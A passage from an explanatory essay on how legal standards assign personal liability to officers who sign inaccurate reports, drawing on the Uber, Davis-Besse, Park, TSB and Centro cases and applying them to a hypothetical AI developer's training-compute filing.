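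A court deciding such a motion assumes that the allegations are true, so this one did not find that Brown had lied, and no court will now decide whether he did. The parties told the judge on July 2, 2025 that they had settled in principle, but on November 20 the SEC dropped the whole case with prejudice, so it can't bring the same claims again. The SEC's *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025) attributes the decision to "the exercise of its discretion". The law firm McGuireWoods notes in *SEC Voluntarily Dismisses Landmark Enforcement Action Against SolarWinds and Its CISO* (2025) that the dismissal does not address what may have changed since July.

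The case therefore offers some evidence that financial reporting rules fit technical assurances awkwardly, but little about whether Brown was honest. The claims that survived concerned a public web page, while those about the company's internal system for getting information to its executives failed.

### Uber: a good record and an edited summary

Uber's staff handled their part of the breach response well. In November 2016 a hacker emailed Joseph Sullivan, the chief security officer, to say that the company had been breached, and his team confirmed it within 24 hours. The hackers had taken data on about 57 million users and drivers, including about 600,000 driver's license numbers. The team kept a shared log of its actions and open questions.

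The FTC was already investigating Uber over a similar 2014 breach, and Sullivan had testified to it under oath ten days before the email arrived. According to the Ninth Circuit's *USA v. Sullivan* (2025), he and his team knew that news of the new breach would "play very badly based on previous assertions" to the agency. Uber paid the hackers $100,000 through its bug bounty program, which normally rewards researchers for reporting security flaws. It also had them sign a non-disclosure agreement that falsely stated they had taken no data. When an employee questioned the false statement, Sullivan insisted that it stay, according to the Justice Department's *Former Chief Security Officer For Uber Charged With Obstruction Of Justice*.

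Senior executives received only some of the information. Sullivan told the chief executive, Travis Kalanick, that the hackers had signed. He told other employees that he had informed the general counsel about the arrangement, but he had not. An employee who worried about the FTC therefore had little reason to report the concern, because they could reasonably have assumed that the general counsel was handling it.

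After Dara Khosrowshahi became chief executive in 2017, Sullivan had to brief him on the incident. Sullivan asked his team for a summary and then edited their draft. The criminal complaint alleged that he removed the details of what the hackers had taken and added a false statement that Uber had paid them only after identifying them. The Ninth Circuit gave a similar account, in which Sullivan told Khosrowshahi that nobody had downloaded any data, misstated when Uber had paid the hackers, and left out the amount and the scale of the breach.

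Khosrowshahi could have reread that email without finding the problem. He would probably have found it in minutes by questioning a member of the response team or asking for their draft. When he learned the truth, he fired Sullivan and disclosed the breach.

A jury convicted Sullivan in October 2022 of obstructing the FTC's investigation and of concealing a felony (misprision). The judge gave him three years' probation and a $50,000 fine, according to the Justice Department's *Former Chief Security Officer Of Uber Sentenced To Three Years’ Probation*. On appeal, Sullivan argued that the jury might have convicted him merely for staying silent when he personally had no duty to tell the FTC anything. The appeals court did not decide whether silence alone would have been a crime. Uber did have a duty to disclose, and the judges saw no realistic way the jury could have convicted Sullivan without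 also finding that he had willfully caused Uber to break that duty. The Supreme Court declined to hear his case, according to its *Order List* (2026) of June 29.

A manager in the middle of the reporting chain can be guilty of obstruction for deliberately keeping a fact from the people preparing the company's answer to a federal agency, even if only the company has a duty to answer.

### Davis-Besse: liability that stopped in the middle

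In August 2001 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) warned of cracking at a type of nuclear plant that included Davis-Besse, near Toledo, Ohio. The cracks affected nozzles in the reactor head, the lid of the vessel that holds the fuel. The NRC wanted these plants inspected by the end of the year. Davis-Besse's operator, FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company, asked to delay its inspection until the plant shut down for refuelling a few months later.

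The NRC's staff could not look at the reactor head while the plant was running, so they depended on the company's account of past inspections. The company sent three written responses and met the staff many times. The NRC allowed the plant to run until February 2002 partly because of this information, according to its notice in the Federal Register (2006). When workers inspected the head, they found five cracked nozzles and a football-sized cavity where boric acid had corroded the metal.

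David Geisen, an engineering manager, had helped prepare the company's documents and presentations to the NRC. The Justice Department's *Former FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company Employee Convicted for Concealing Information* says the trial proved that he had falsely presented past inspections as adequate to show that the plant could run safely into early 2002. The jury convicted him in 2007 on three counts of concealing a material fact and making a false statement. According to the Justice Department, his sentence was four months of home confinement, three years' probation, 200 hours of community service, a $7,500 fine and a ban on working for NRC license holders during the probation. The Sixth Circuit's *USA v. David Geisen* (2010) upheld the conviction and approved the judge's instruction on deliberate ignorance, which lets jurors treat someone who deliberately avoided learning a fact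 as having known it.

Prosecutors also charged Andrew Siemaszko, an engineer at the plant, and Rodney Cook, a contractor. Siemaszko had a separate trial, where the main dispute was whether he had intended to deceive, according to *Nuclear Regs, False Statements, and Boric Acid Corrosion* (2010). The jury convicted him, while a different jury acquitted Cook.

Three people went to trial, and nobody senior to Geisen faced criminal charges. The company avoided prosecution by agreeing to pay $28 million, the largest fine a nuclear plant operator had ever faced. EHS Today's *FirstEnergy Fined $28 Million for Hiding Davis-Besse Damage from NRC*, which reported the deal, described Siemaszko, one of the three people tried, as the "whistleblower" in the case.

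The executives may have believed what their engineers gave them, so this doesn't prove that they knew about the inspections and escaped prosecution. But prosecutors in a false-statement case have to prove what a person knew, and that is easier with people who handled the inspection records and wrote the drafts. An executive who reads only the finished letter leaves less evidence of knowledge. Leaving out detail makes a report easier for executives to read, and it probably also protects them from prosecution.

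### What the law asks of record-keepers themselves

Record-keepers have some duties that don't depend on an executive's signature. SEC Rule 13b2-1 forbids anyone, from a junior clerk to a finance chief, to falsify the books, records and accounts that listed companies must keep, or to cause someone else to falsify them. The rule's text does not require the SEC to prove an intent to deceive. If a clerk backdates an invoice because a manager told them to, both break the rule.

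However, the rule is about accounting and protects only records that reflect a company's transactions and assets. It would cover an invoice for chip time, but might not cover a log of which jobs ran on the chips. The SolarWinds court refused to extend accounting controls to cybersecurity, which suggests that judges would be cautious about reading this rule broadly. The rule would not apply to most privately held AI developers.

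The nuclear rules fit technical records much better. Under 10 CFR 50.9, information that a license holder gives the NRC, or that the NRC requires it to keep, must be complete and accurate in all material respects. This duty falls on the company, which can violate it through a material error made in good faith. Under 10 CFR 50.5, an individual employee or contractor must not deliberately submit information that they know to be incomplete or inaccurate in a way that matters to the NRC. The NRC investigated both the company and individual employees at Davis-Besse under these two rules, according to the Federal Register.

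Section 50.5 covers submissions to the license holder as well as to the NRC, which is its most useful feature for a chain of assurances. An engineer who knowingly gives his own manager a false inspection result can break the rule before the license holder sends anything to the NRC.

If a regulator applied the same two rules to the compute case, the company would be in breach for filing the wrong total, regardless of what anyone knew. The engineer would not be in breach, because he disclosed the gap. The manager would be in breach if he had deleted the note to keep the company under the threshold, but not if he had dropped it through carelessness. This seems a fairly sensible way to distribute liability. Its weakness is that only the company could discipline a careless manager.

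### False reports that nobody ordered

Many false reports come from people who, unlike Sullivan, have nothing to hide but have received more instructions than they can carry out.

For *Lying to Ourselves* (2015), Leonard Wong and Stephen Gerras, professors at the US Army War College, held discussions with Army officers of several ranks about the reports they submit. Officers often began by insisting that they would never submit a false report. When asked about particular requirements, such as mandatory training, they described signing off on things that had not happened, using milder terms such as "checking the box".

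The study's best-known number comes from earlier research that Wong published in 2002. He added up all the training that company commanders had to give their soldiers in a year and got 297 days, but they had only 256 days available. Even an honest, hard-working commander could not comply, yet his superiors still expected him to report full compliance. Nobody told him to lie, but he had to either sign anyway or report a failure that every other unit also had and wasn't reporting.

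Wong and Gerras borrow the term "ethical fading" for what they think happens to officers who file false training reports. The officers gradually stop seeing the choice as a moral one. A false report comes to feel like paperwork, and they still think of themselves as honest. The people who receive the reports often know that the figures are unreliable and pass them on anyway.

The officers in the study were not a random sample, and Wong and Gerras do not estimate what share of reports is false or which requirements produce the most falsehoods. The 41-day gap was more than a decade old when they cited it. People in a group may also exaggerate, or admit to things because a colleague just did. An army is also an unusual employer, because an officer can't easily refuse a requirement or resign over one. But the calculation of the gap doesn't depend on anyone's candour, and a similar gap can arise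 in any organisation that issues requirements without adding up the time they take.

It would apply to an evaluation team with five days to run 40 safety tests. If the sub-certification form has only one box, for "testing complete", the team's manager is in much the same position as the company commander. The manager may tick the box after running 31 tests properly and skimming the rest, and feel that this was close enough.

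Harsher penalties for false statements would not give either of them more days. Wong and Gerras recommend that the Army admit the problem, issue fewer requirements and have its leaders report truthfully even when compliance is incomplete. For the evaluation team, this means that the manager can write "31 of 40" on the form and the officer treats it as an ordinary answer.

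## How much care an officer must take before relying on staff

A manager who writes a specific figure on the form, such as "31 of 40", gives the officer something she can act on. More often she is told only that everything is fine, and must decide whether to accept that. Relying on staff means acting on their account without checking the facts herself. Nobody could run a large company without doing this, and the law doesn't forbid it. But legal standards differ on how much an officer must do before relying on an account, and on what happens to her if it turns out to be false.

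Four standards cover most of the ground. From strictest to most lenient, an officer is liable:

- by position, if she had the authority to prevent or correct a violation and it happened anyway;
- for want of reasonable steps, if she checked and supervised less than a competent person in her job would have done;
- for want of good faith, if she consciously ignored signs that she should not rely on her staff;
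- for knowledge, if she knew the report was false or deliberately avoided finding out.

Stricter standards generally carry lighter penalties. The best-known defendant under the strictest standard was fined $50 a count, while an officer who willfully certifies a false report under section 906 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act faces up to 20 years in prison. The standards come from different fields of law, so one false report can expose an officer to more than one.

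### Responsibility by position

Buffalo Pharmacal bought drugs from manufacturers, repacked them under its own label and shipped them across state lines. Some of the drugs were adulterated or mislabelled. The jury could not agree about the company but convicted its president and general manager, Dotterweich. Prosecutors had offered no proof that he knew of the shipments. An appeals court threw out the conviction, but the US Supreme Court reinstated it in *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943). The Court held that everyone with "a responsible share" in the forbidden transaction commits the offence, even if they are unaware of doing wrong. It refused to define which employees have such a share and left that to prosecutors, judges and juries.

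They argued that Congress chose to place the risk on the people who sold drugs because sellers had at least the opportunity to inform themselves, while the public had no means of checking a drug. For reports, this approach has the further advantage that an officer gains nothing by staying ignorant.

Under the same statute, however, a dealer who in good faith obtained a signed guarantee from the supplier was immune from prosecution, though an assurance from the dealer's own employees gave no immunity. The SEC's certificate for asset-backed securities similarly distinguishes between outside companies and the signer's own staff.

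John Park's case shows how the standard applies to an executive who delegated in the ordinary way. Park was president of Acme Markets, a food chain with about 36,000 employees, 874 shops and 16 warehouses. In April 1970 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wrote to him about rodents in the Philadelphia warehouse. In late 1971 its inspectors spent 12 days at the Baltimore warehouse and found mouse droppings, gaps under the doors and a hole chewed in a bale of Jello. The FDA wrote to Park again in January 1972, and he consulted the vice president for legal affairs, who told him that the Baltimore division's vice president was investigating and would correct the problem. When inspectors returned in March, the warehouse was cleaner, but they still found contaminated food.

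Acme pleaded guilty. Park went to trial and testified that he had left sanitation to "dependable subordinates" and that he could have done nothing more constructive than what they were already doing. Most chief executives would probably have acted much as he did that January. But on cross-examination he conceded that the same people, apart from the division vice president, were responsible for sanitation in both Philadelphia and Baltimore. The jury convicted him on all five counts.

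In *United States v. Park* (1975), six US Supreme Court justices upheld an officer's conviction. They held that officers with authority over food safety must seek out and remedy violations and, above all, put measures in place to prevent them. Prosecutors make their basic case by showing that the officer had the authority to prevent or promptly correct the violation and failed to do so. They need not prove that he took part in it or knew of it.

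Park's reliance on his staff still mattered because he had raised it as a defence. The appeals court thought the jury should not have heard about the 1970 letter. The US Supreme Court disagreed, because the letter showed that Park was on notice before the Baltimore inspection that he could not rely on these staff to keep warehouses clean.

An officer can defend herself by producing some evidence that she was powerless to prevent or correct the violation. Prosecutors must then prove beyond reasonable doubt that she had that power. Park had not asked for a jury instruction on this defense, and the justices hinted that it would not have saved him. Even if no president could control daily conditions in 874 shops, he could presumably deal with basic sanitation in 16 warehouses. A chief technology officer who can order a recount is not powerless over a compute total, even if she understands little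 of the logs. An officer who signs as a formality and has no authority over the engineers might be able to use the defense.

Justice Murphy, who dissented in Dotterweich's case, objected that guilt is personal and that courts should not lightly impute it to someone with no evil intention. In Park's case, Justice Stewart accepted a rule based on negligence but objected to the jury instruction, which he paraphrased as "You must find the defendant guilty if you conclude that he is guilty." He thought the trial judge had left the jury to decide for itself what "responsible" meant.

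Both objections are stronger for reports than for warehouses. A president can have a warehouse cleaned and inspected until it is free of rats. A long technical report contains hundreds of figures, and even a well-run team will occasionally get one wrong. If signing a report with any material error were a crime, careful and careless officers could be convicted of the same offense. Prosecutors can decline to charge a careful officer, but she would have to rely on their discretion.

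### Reasonable steps

Under the UK's Senior Managers Regime, each senior manager in a bank has a written statement of responsibilities and must take reasonable steps to ensure the business they run follows the rules. Reasonable steps are the checks and supervision that a competent person in the manager's position would have carried out. The regulator has to prove that the manager did not take these steps, because in 2016 Parliament dropped a plan to put the burden of proof on managers.

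The case of Carlos Abarca, chief information officer of the retail bank TSB, is the most useful one for an officer who depends on technical assurances. Linklaters' *PRA takes the UK's first enforcement action* describes the action against him as the first for breach of the conduct rules for senior managers. TSB, which had about 5.2 million customers, planned to move its services to a new computer platform in April 2018. A sister company, SABIS, had built the platform with 85 subcontractors, four of which it considered critical. Abarca was responsible for the relationship with SABIS and had run its Spanish arm before he joined TSB.

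According to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2023), SABIS sent Abarca a letter about its readiness on April 5. SABIS had asked its critical subcontractors for confirmations only the day before, and three had replied. A few tests were unfinished, but SABIS felt "comfortable" that they would turn up no cause for concern. Most of the confirmations also mentioned unfinished tasks or tests. SABIS referred to the confirmations in its letter but did not send them to TSB.

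On April 17, Abarca gave the board an attestation that covered SABIS in a single paragraph. It ended, "I am satisfied that this confirmation can be relied upon." TSB switched to the new platform that weekend, and customers immediately had trouble reaching their accounts online, by phone and in branches. The disruption affected 1.9 million customers, and TSB took until December to resolve it.

The regulator found several faults in how Abarca had relied on the letter:

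- SABIS had partly described what it intended or expected, and Abarca passed this on as an assurance of readiness.
- He knew that some tests were unfinished, but did not ask for an updated letter once the date for finishing them had come.
- He did not find out whether SABIS had critically assessed what its subcontractors told it.
- Nobody put the letter in the board papers, so the directors had only his paragraph.

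Earlier, in October 2017, Abarca and other executives had reported problems with the services already running on the new platform, but he did not ensure that TSB formally reassessed whether SABIS could handle the rest.

The Prudential Regulation Authority did not find that Abarca had been dishonest or reckless. It fined him £81,620, which was 15% of his annual income less a discount for settling. No tribunal tested the findings because he settled, but they give a fairly precise account of unreasonable reliance. Abarca could rely on SABIS for technical detail, but he had to ask what its confidence was based on and tell the board.

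An Australian court set a different limit on reliance when it decided what directors must read for themselves. One arm of Centro, a property group, classified about A$1.5 billion of short-term debt as long-term in its 2007 accounts. It also failed to disclose that it had guaranteed about US$1.75 billion of an associated company's short-term debts. Seven directors, including the chief executive, approved the accounts. They relied on management and the group's reporting processes, and nobody claimed that they had been warned not to.

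In *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Healey* (2011), the Federal Court of Australia found that all seven directors had breached their duties. The judge called them intelligent, experienced and conscientious, and noted that nobody had questioned their honesty. But they knew about the company's debts and guarantees, or should have. If they had read the accounts carefully and compared them with that knowledge, they would have seen that something was missing.

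The Centro directors pointed to a New Zealand case in which the court had acquitted a carpet company's directors over a similar misclassified debt. Those directors had relied on specialist accountants to apply a complex new standard, and the judge called it "utterly unrealistic" to say that they should have done that work themselves. The Federal Court of Australia accepted this and did not expect the Centro directors to master accounting standards or examine data outside their own knowledge. But the law required them to approve the accounts personally, and they could not delegate reading them.

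For a compute report, this suggests that the officer must read the finished report and compare it with what she already knows, but need not count the operations again herself. If she approved the budget for two clusters last spring and the report mentions only one, she can't defend herself by saying she relied on the engineers who wrote it.

The same judgment quotes a list of factors from an earlier Australian case for deciding whether reliance was reasonable. A court should ask:

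- whether the task is one that an officer can properly leave to others;
- whether the facts should have prompted an inquiry;
- whether the officer honestly believed the other person to be competent and trustworthy;
- how risky the matter was;
- what the officer did to check.

Wells Fargo's John Stumpf would have struggled with most of these because he accepted an assurance from a manager he no longer trusted to deal with the misconduct.

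In March 2026 the same court applied the duty of care to a company's executives and board in a single case. The company, Star Entertainment, was a casino group that had dealt with a gambling promoter despite reports of its criminal links. *Federal Court finds two Star Entertainment senior executives breached duties*, an announcement by Australia's corporate regulator, ASIC, reports that the court found two executives in breach. The chief executive, Matthias Bekier, had not dealt properly with a KPMG report on weaknesses in the company's money-laundering controls and had not raised a problem with customers' payment cards with the board. Paula Martin, the chief legal and risk officer, had not properly informed and advised the board and had been involved in misleading the company's bank. The court cleared the seven non-executive directors, and ASIC decided not to appeal against that part of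 the ruling.

The non-executives seem to have escaped narrowly. According to LSJ, the journal of the Law Society of New South Wales, the court sharply criticised them for insufficient scrutiny, and boards can rely on management only until obvious red flags require them to ask harder questions. The directors had argued that nobody could expect them to read hundreds of pages before each meeting. Clayton Utz's *The role of AI in corporate governance* reports that the judge criticised this argument, and adds that a director who uses AI to get through the papers must still exercise her own judgement. Corrs' *Governance accountability after ASIC v Bekier & Ors* quotes the court's view that boards must "control the information they receive".

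Halstead, Brolsma and colleagues (2026) report in *ASIC v Bekier* that in June the court fined Bekier A$700,000 and disqualified him for six years, and fined Martin A$400,000 and disqualified her for seven. An executive who signs a technical report is usually in Bekier and Martin's position, not the directors', because warnings that reach her go no further unless she passes them on.

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 applies the reasonable-steps idea to a company's answers to its regulator, a situation unusually similar to AI reporting. When Ofcom, the communications regulator, demands information from an online service, it can require the company to name a senior manager who is able to ensure a proper answer. If the company then knowingly or recklessly gives a false answer, the named manager also commits an offence if she failed to take all reasonable steps to prevent it. She would not commit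 an offence if everyone at the company believed the false answer with good reason. Naming a manager also establishes in advance which of the many people involved must check the answer.

An advantage of a reasonable-steps standard is that an officer can meet it. She can't guarantee that a report is right, but she can read it, supervise the people who write it, and follow up on anything that looks odd. If she does that and a figure is still wrong, she has made an honest error, and under the Centro judgment a mistake alone does not prove a lack of care.

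An officer learns exactly which steps were reasonable only after something has gone wrong. Judges say they assess conduct without hindsight, but Abarca's regulator judged his paragraph after a failure that had affected 1.9 million people. An officer who fears being judged in hindsight may collect documents to protect herself instead of asking questions. TSB kept evidence of readiness in a virtual data room, and someone had uploaded the SABIS letter to it.

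British ministers have been more worried about the cost of running the Senior Managers Regime. In July 2025 the Treasury and the financial regulators consulted on reducing it, mainly through fewer approvals and less paperwork. They did not propose dropping the reasonable steps test.

### Good-faith reliance

Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where the law is more lenient about relying on colleagues. Under section 141(e) of the Delaware General Corporation Law, a director is "fully protected" when she relies in good faith on the company's records or on information from its officers, employees or board committees. She can also rely on an outside adviser if the company chose the adviser with reasonable care and she reasonably believes the matter is within the adviser's competence.

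However, the section protects only directors. A chief technology officer who signs the compute report but has no seat on the board can't invoke it, although directors who rely on her can. The protection also covers only duties owed to the company and its stockholders, so it gives a director no defence against a regulator whose rules require reasonable steps.

In a 1992 passage quoted in the Centro judgment, an Australian judge reasoned that a company could not do business if directors could not trust its employees to attend to the details. A director could therefore rely on them "without verification" unless the warning signs were so plain that no prudent person would have done so. An appeal court later doubted that the rule was this generous. But the judge's argument about how companies work is still a good one, because an officer who checks every number equally closely will have no time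 left to investigate the doubtful ones.

Good faith therefore depends largely on red flags, which are signs of error or misconduct that should prompt an officer to inquire further. The Philadelphia letter was one for Park, and the unfinished tests were one for Abarca. Other red flags are less direct, such as a total just below a legal threshold, a team that always reports perfect results, or an answer that arrives much sooner than the work could have been done.

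Whether an officer is liable for missing a red flag depends on the legal standard. Where the law demands reasonable steps, she can be liable for missing a sign she should have noticed. In Delaware, a claim that directors failed in their oversight requires bad faith, meaning that they made no honest effort to set up a system for reporting problems to them, or that they had one and consciously disregarded what it reported. An officer who understands a warning and decides to do nothing about it has probably acted in bad faith, while one who misreads it or responds feebly usually has not.

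In 2023, the Delaware Court of Chancery held in *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation* that this duty of oversight applies to officers as well as directors, which had been unsettled until then. Stockholders had sued David Fairhurst, the company's global head of human resources, alleging that he had ignored signs of widespread sexual harassment and had himself harassed staff. The court held that these allegations were enough to state a claim for breach of the duty. It reasoned that directors depend on officers for information, so an officer must make a good-faith effort to gather it and report red flags upwards.

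The duty usually covers only the officer's own area of responsibility. A head of human resources need not monitor the accounts, although an egregious red flag may oblige an officer to speak up about someone else's area. The court decided only whether the allegations, if true, would amount to a breach, not whether Fairhurst had done what the stockholders claimed. It dismissed the case a few weeks later on other grounds.

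The duty to report red flags upward is probably the most valuable part of the ruling for a company that reports on technical matters. A head of infrastructure could breach this duty by learning that a compute total is incomplete and saying nothing because the filing belongs to the legal department. But stockholders would have to show bad faith, which is hard to prove without a revealing email. People who are honest but not very curious would mostly escape liability, even though many wrong reports come from them.

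### Knowledge

An officer is guilty under Section 906 only if they know that the report doesn't comply, so bad faith about supervision isn't enough. Prosecutors first used the section against a chief executive in the case of Richard Scrushy, the founder of HealthSouth, a chain of rehabilitation hospitals. The company had overstated its earnings by about $2.7 billion over several years, and five of its former chief financial officers pleaded guilty. Several people who had carried out the fraud testified that Scrushy knew about it. His lawyers replied that the witnesses had deceived him and were now seeking lighter sentences. In June 2005 the jury acquitted him on every count, including false certification.

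Jurors do not give reasons, so the verdict does not establish that they believed him. In 2009 an Alabama judge hearing a stockholders' civil suit, which required less proof, found that Scrushy had known of the fraud and ordered him to pay the company nearly $2.9 billion. The contrast shows how much the standard of proof matters when the main evidence of an executive's knowledge comes from subordinates who have admitted to lying.

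Officers can't always avoid liability by deliberately remaining ignorant. The law treats wilful blindness as equivalent to knowledge, and the Supreme Court set out a test for it in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011). The officer must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists, and must take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it.

The case was a civil dispute over deep fryers. A Hong Kong company developing a fryer for Sunbeam, an American home-appliance company, bought a rival's fryer and copied everything except the cosmetic features. The model it bought was sold overseas and carried no US patent markings. The company then asked a lawyer to check whether its fryer infringed any patents, but didn't tell him the fryer was a copy. The lawyer missed the rival's patent and gave a favourable opinion. The justices thought a jury could easily find that the company's president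 had kept the lawyer uninformed so that the president could plead ignorance later.

The lawyer's opinion was genuine, but it was worth little because the client had withheld information. Other expert assurances can fail in the same way. For example, an officer could remove an entry from a record and then ask an engineer to confirm the sum.

The Court also distinguished wilful blindness from recklessness and negligence, neither of which counts as knowing. A reckless person knows of a substantial and unjustified risk and goes ahead, while a negligent person should have known of the risk but did not. Criminal courts use similar tests. In the Davis-Besse case, for example, the appeals court approved the instruction on deliberate ignorance.

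Murphy's point that guilt is personal is the best argument for requiring knowledge, at least where the penalty is a long prison sentence. Few people would want to imprison an officer for 20 years because she asked too few questions. But a knowledge standard on its own gives officers a reason to stay ignorant, as does a certificate limited to what the officer knows. The test for wilful blindness only partly corrects this, because it doesn't cover an officer who never becomes suspicious.

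Some laws combine the standards. Under section 414 of the UK's Companies Act 2006, a director commits an offence over defective accounts only if he knew of the defect or was reckless about it, and also failed to take reasonable steps. He can therefore defend himself by showing that he was only careless, or that he saw the risk and did what he reasonably could to prevent the defect.

### One omitted training run under all four standards

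Suppose a developer must report the training compute of its newest model. An engineer adds up the runs and gets 9.2 × 10²⁵ operations. He leaves out a run from June because he thinks another team has counted it. That run used 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations, so the true total is 1.07 × 10²⁶, just over the 10²⁶ threshold.

Two days before the filing, one of the engineer's colleagues emails the chief technology officer: "I think the total is missing the June run. Could someone check?" The officer meets the engineer in the corridor and asks whether the total is right. He says it is, and he believes it. She signs the report that afternoon and keeps no note of the conversation.

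If she were liable because of her position, she would have almost no defence. The report was within her authority, she could have ordered a recount, and the engineer's assurance would help her no more than having dependable subordinates helped Park. The email would make the case easier to prosecute, but she would probably be liable without it.

Under a reasonable-steps standard she would probably be liable too. The email named a particular run. A competent officer would have asked about that run and requested the list of runs behind the total, which would have taken a few minutes. She asked only a general question, and only of the person whose work the email had questioned. Her best argument would be that she responded promptly, but Abarca had a written assurance and it did not protect him.

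Delaware's good-faith standard would probably protect her. A red flag reached her and she made some attempt to deal with it. The attempt was poor, but nothing suggests she knew she was neglecting her duty.

She would not be guilty under a knowledge standard, since she believed the number. A prosecutor might claim wilful blindness because she chose an oral answer from the person most likely to say yes. That claim would succeed only if she already thought it highly probable that the run was missing and picked the engineer to avoid confirming it. The fact that she asked at all is evidence against this, since an officer who intends to stay ignorant does not usually ask.

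Small changes in what she did would alter these answers:

| What the officer did | Position | Reasonable steps | Good faith | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Received no warning, asked what the total left out, and got a wrong answer | Liable unless powerless | Probably not liable | Not liable | Not guilty |
| Received the email, asked a general question, and signed | Liable | Probably liable | Probably not liable | Not guilty |
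| Understood the email, decided to ignore it, and signed | Liable | Liable | Probably liable | Guilty only if she knew or was wilfully blind |
| Thought a run was very probably missing, told the colleague to stop looking, and signed | Liable | Liable | Liable | Probably guilty |

The number in the report is the same in all four rows, but only the strictest standard gives the same result in each, because it ignores most of what the officer did. Of the four standards, only reasonable steps distinguishes an officer who asked a useful question from one who asked a useless one. That seems to be the distinction a regulator should care about most, because a useful question has a fair chance of getting the report corrected before anyone files it.

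### What to ask and what to write down

An officer often can't tell in advance which standard a court or regulator will apply. It makes sense for her to prepare to meet the reasonable-steps standard, since doing so will normally satisfy the two more lenient ones as well. Only an accurate report dependably protects her from liability by position, and asking good questions also makes an accurate report more likely.

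Before she relies on an answer, she should ask the person who did the work:

- What does this figure or finding leave out?
- Which parts of the work have you finished, and which do you expect to finish?
- Which parts did you check yourself, and which did someone else tell you?
- Has anyone disagreed with this or raised a concern, and what happened to it?
- Has anything changed since you gave this assurance?

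The officer should also ask herself whether the draft fits what she has already seen in budgets, schedules and earlier reports. If the same people or process produced an error before, she should find out what has changed since. If an assurance comes from someone who would benefit from a particular answer, she should ask a second person who would not.

When a warning names something specific, the officer should ask about it and look at a document that would settle the question. In the example, a list of the runs included in the total would have been enough. She should also tell the person who raised the warning what she found, because that person is most likely to notice if the explanation is wrong.

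The officer's record of her inquiries can be short. It should give the date, the names of the people she asked, her questions in roughly the words she used, the answers, and the documents she saw. For each warning, she should note what she did and why she was satisfied. If an answer came with a caveat, she should include the caveat in the report or in the papers given to whoever approves it, and attach the original letter or email. She should write the record the same day and include any remaining doubts, because a note of only reassuring answers will look as if she wrote it to protect herself. If a doubt is so serious that she would rather not write it down, she should not sign yet.

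## Whether personal liability makes reports more accurate

Asking good questions about a report takes an officer's time, and usually an engineer's too. Lawmakers who make the officer personally liable for a false report hope this will persuade her that the time is well spent. A short calculation shows when it will, and some conditions under which liability will make her less likely to ask.

### What a check is worth to the officer

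Suppose the officer cares only about what the report might cost her. She checks it when:

cost of checking < fall in the probability of error × chance of detection × penalty

Suppose checking costs the officer 50, in any unit of money, and cuts the probability of a material error from 10% to 2%. The regulator discovers half of all errors, and the officer pays 2,000 for each one discovered. If she doesn't check, she expects to pay 0.10 × 0.5 × 2,000 = 100. If she does, she expects to pay 0.02 × 0.5 × 2,000 = 20. Checking costs 50 and reduces her expected penalty by 80, so she checks.

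The penalty gets most of the attention in public debate, but the executive's decision to check also depends on three other numbers. If the regulator discovers a quarter of errors instead of half, the same check saves 40 and she skips it. The penalty would then have to exceed 2,500 for her to check. Poor records have a similar effect. If the logs are so disorganized that checking only lowers the error rate to 6%, the check again saves 40, even if the regulator discovers half of errors. But if the engineers attach a list of runs to every compute total, the check might cost her 10, and any penalty above 250 would be enough at the original rates of error and detection.

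The calculation so far assumes that she pays for every discovered error, even one that survived a careful check. Under a reasonable-steps standard, she pays only if she failed to check. Checking then saves her the full 100, and the smallest penalty that makes checking worthwhile falls from 1,250 to 1,000. The more lenient rule therefore gives her a stronger incentive to check, at least if the regulator can tell afterwards whether she did.

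The calculation leaves out several factors. Most officers would hate to sign something false whatever the law said, and many fear a small chance of ruin more than the calculation assumes. Companies also commonly reimburse their managers' legal costs and sometimes their fines. An officer whose employer will repay the whole fine faces embarrassment but almost no financial penalty.

### When it pays not to know

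If the law instead penalises the officer only when she knew that the report was false, she expects to pay nothing if she doesn't check, because she won't know. Checking would cost her 50 and give her no extra protection.

| When the officer pays the penalty | Expected cost if she doesn't check | Expected cost if she checks | Does she check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whenever the regulator discovers an error | 100 | 70 | Yes |
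| Only if she failed to check | 100 | 50 | Yes |
| Only if she knew of the error | 0 | 50 | No |

The prospect of having to correct an error gives her another reason not to check. In 8 cases out of 100, checking reveals an error she would otherwise have missed. Suppose that correcting it costs her 200, because the filing is late and the model's release slips. She will correct it, since knowingly filing the wrong figure would cost her 1,000 on average. But the chance of a correction adds 16 to the expected cost of checking, so she is now 66 better off if she never checks. Raising the penalty to 20,000 doesn't change this, because if she never checks, she never learns enough to incur it.

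People also avoid inconvenient facts when no law is involved. In *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (2007), Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang had participants choose between two payments to themselves. The choice also affected a stranger's payment, which participants could reveal with a free click. Nearly half didn't click, and selfish choices were more common than in a group that saw all the payments from the start, so some people who would have been generous if they had seen the stranger's payments preferred not to see them.

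The rule on wilful blindness doesn't cover an officer who never suspects that a report is false. A law that punishes only known falsehoods therefore needs a separate duty to inquire, with its own penalty.

### Why fining the company may not be enough

A company that is liable for its false reports has a strong reason to want accurate ones, and it can discipline its own staff. Polinsky and Shavell (1993) argue in *Should Employees Be Subject to Fines and Imprisonment* that the state may still have reason to punish employees, because their employer may be unable to punish them hard enough.

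In their example, taking care costs an employee $2,000 and cuts the chance of a $500,000 accident from 4% to 1%, which reduces the expected harm by $15,000. The company pays for the whole harm, so it wants him to take care. But the worst it can do to him is withhold his pay, about $32,300. Taking care improves his chance of keeping that pay by three percentage points, which is worth roughly $970 to him. That is less than the $2,000 it costs him, so he doesn't do it.

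If the state can also fine the employee $100,000, he stands to lose about $133,300 in an accident. Being careful lowers the chance of an accident by three percentage points, which reduces his expected loss by about $4,000, so he takes care. The company has to raise his wages to cover the risk of a fine, but its cost per unit of output still falls from $50,000 to $38,000, or to $37,000 if the state reduces the company's own liability by the amount of the fine.

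The argument for fining employees depends on the state being able to collect more from an employee than the employer can. Polinsky and Shavell think it usually can, because someone facing jail for an unpaid fine will borrow from friends and relatives, while someone who loses a civil suit may hide his assets. They would hold companies liable for all the harm the companies cause, and employees only for negligence. They would add prison where even a fine is too small to make an employee careful enough, provided that imprisonment doesn't cost society too much.

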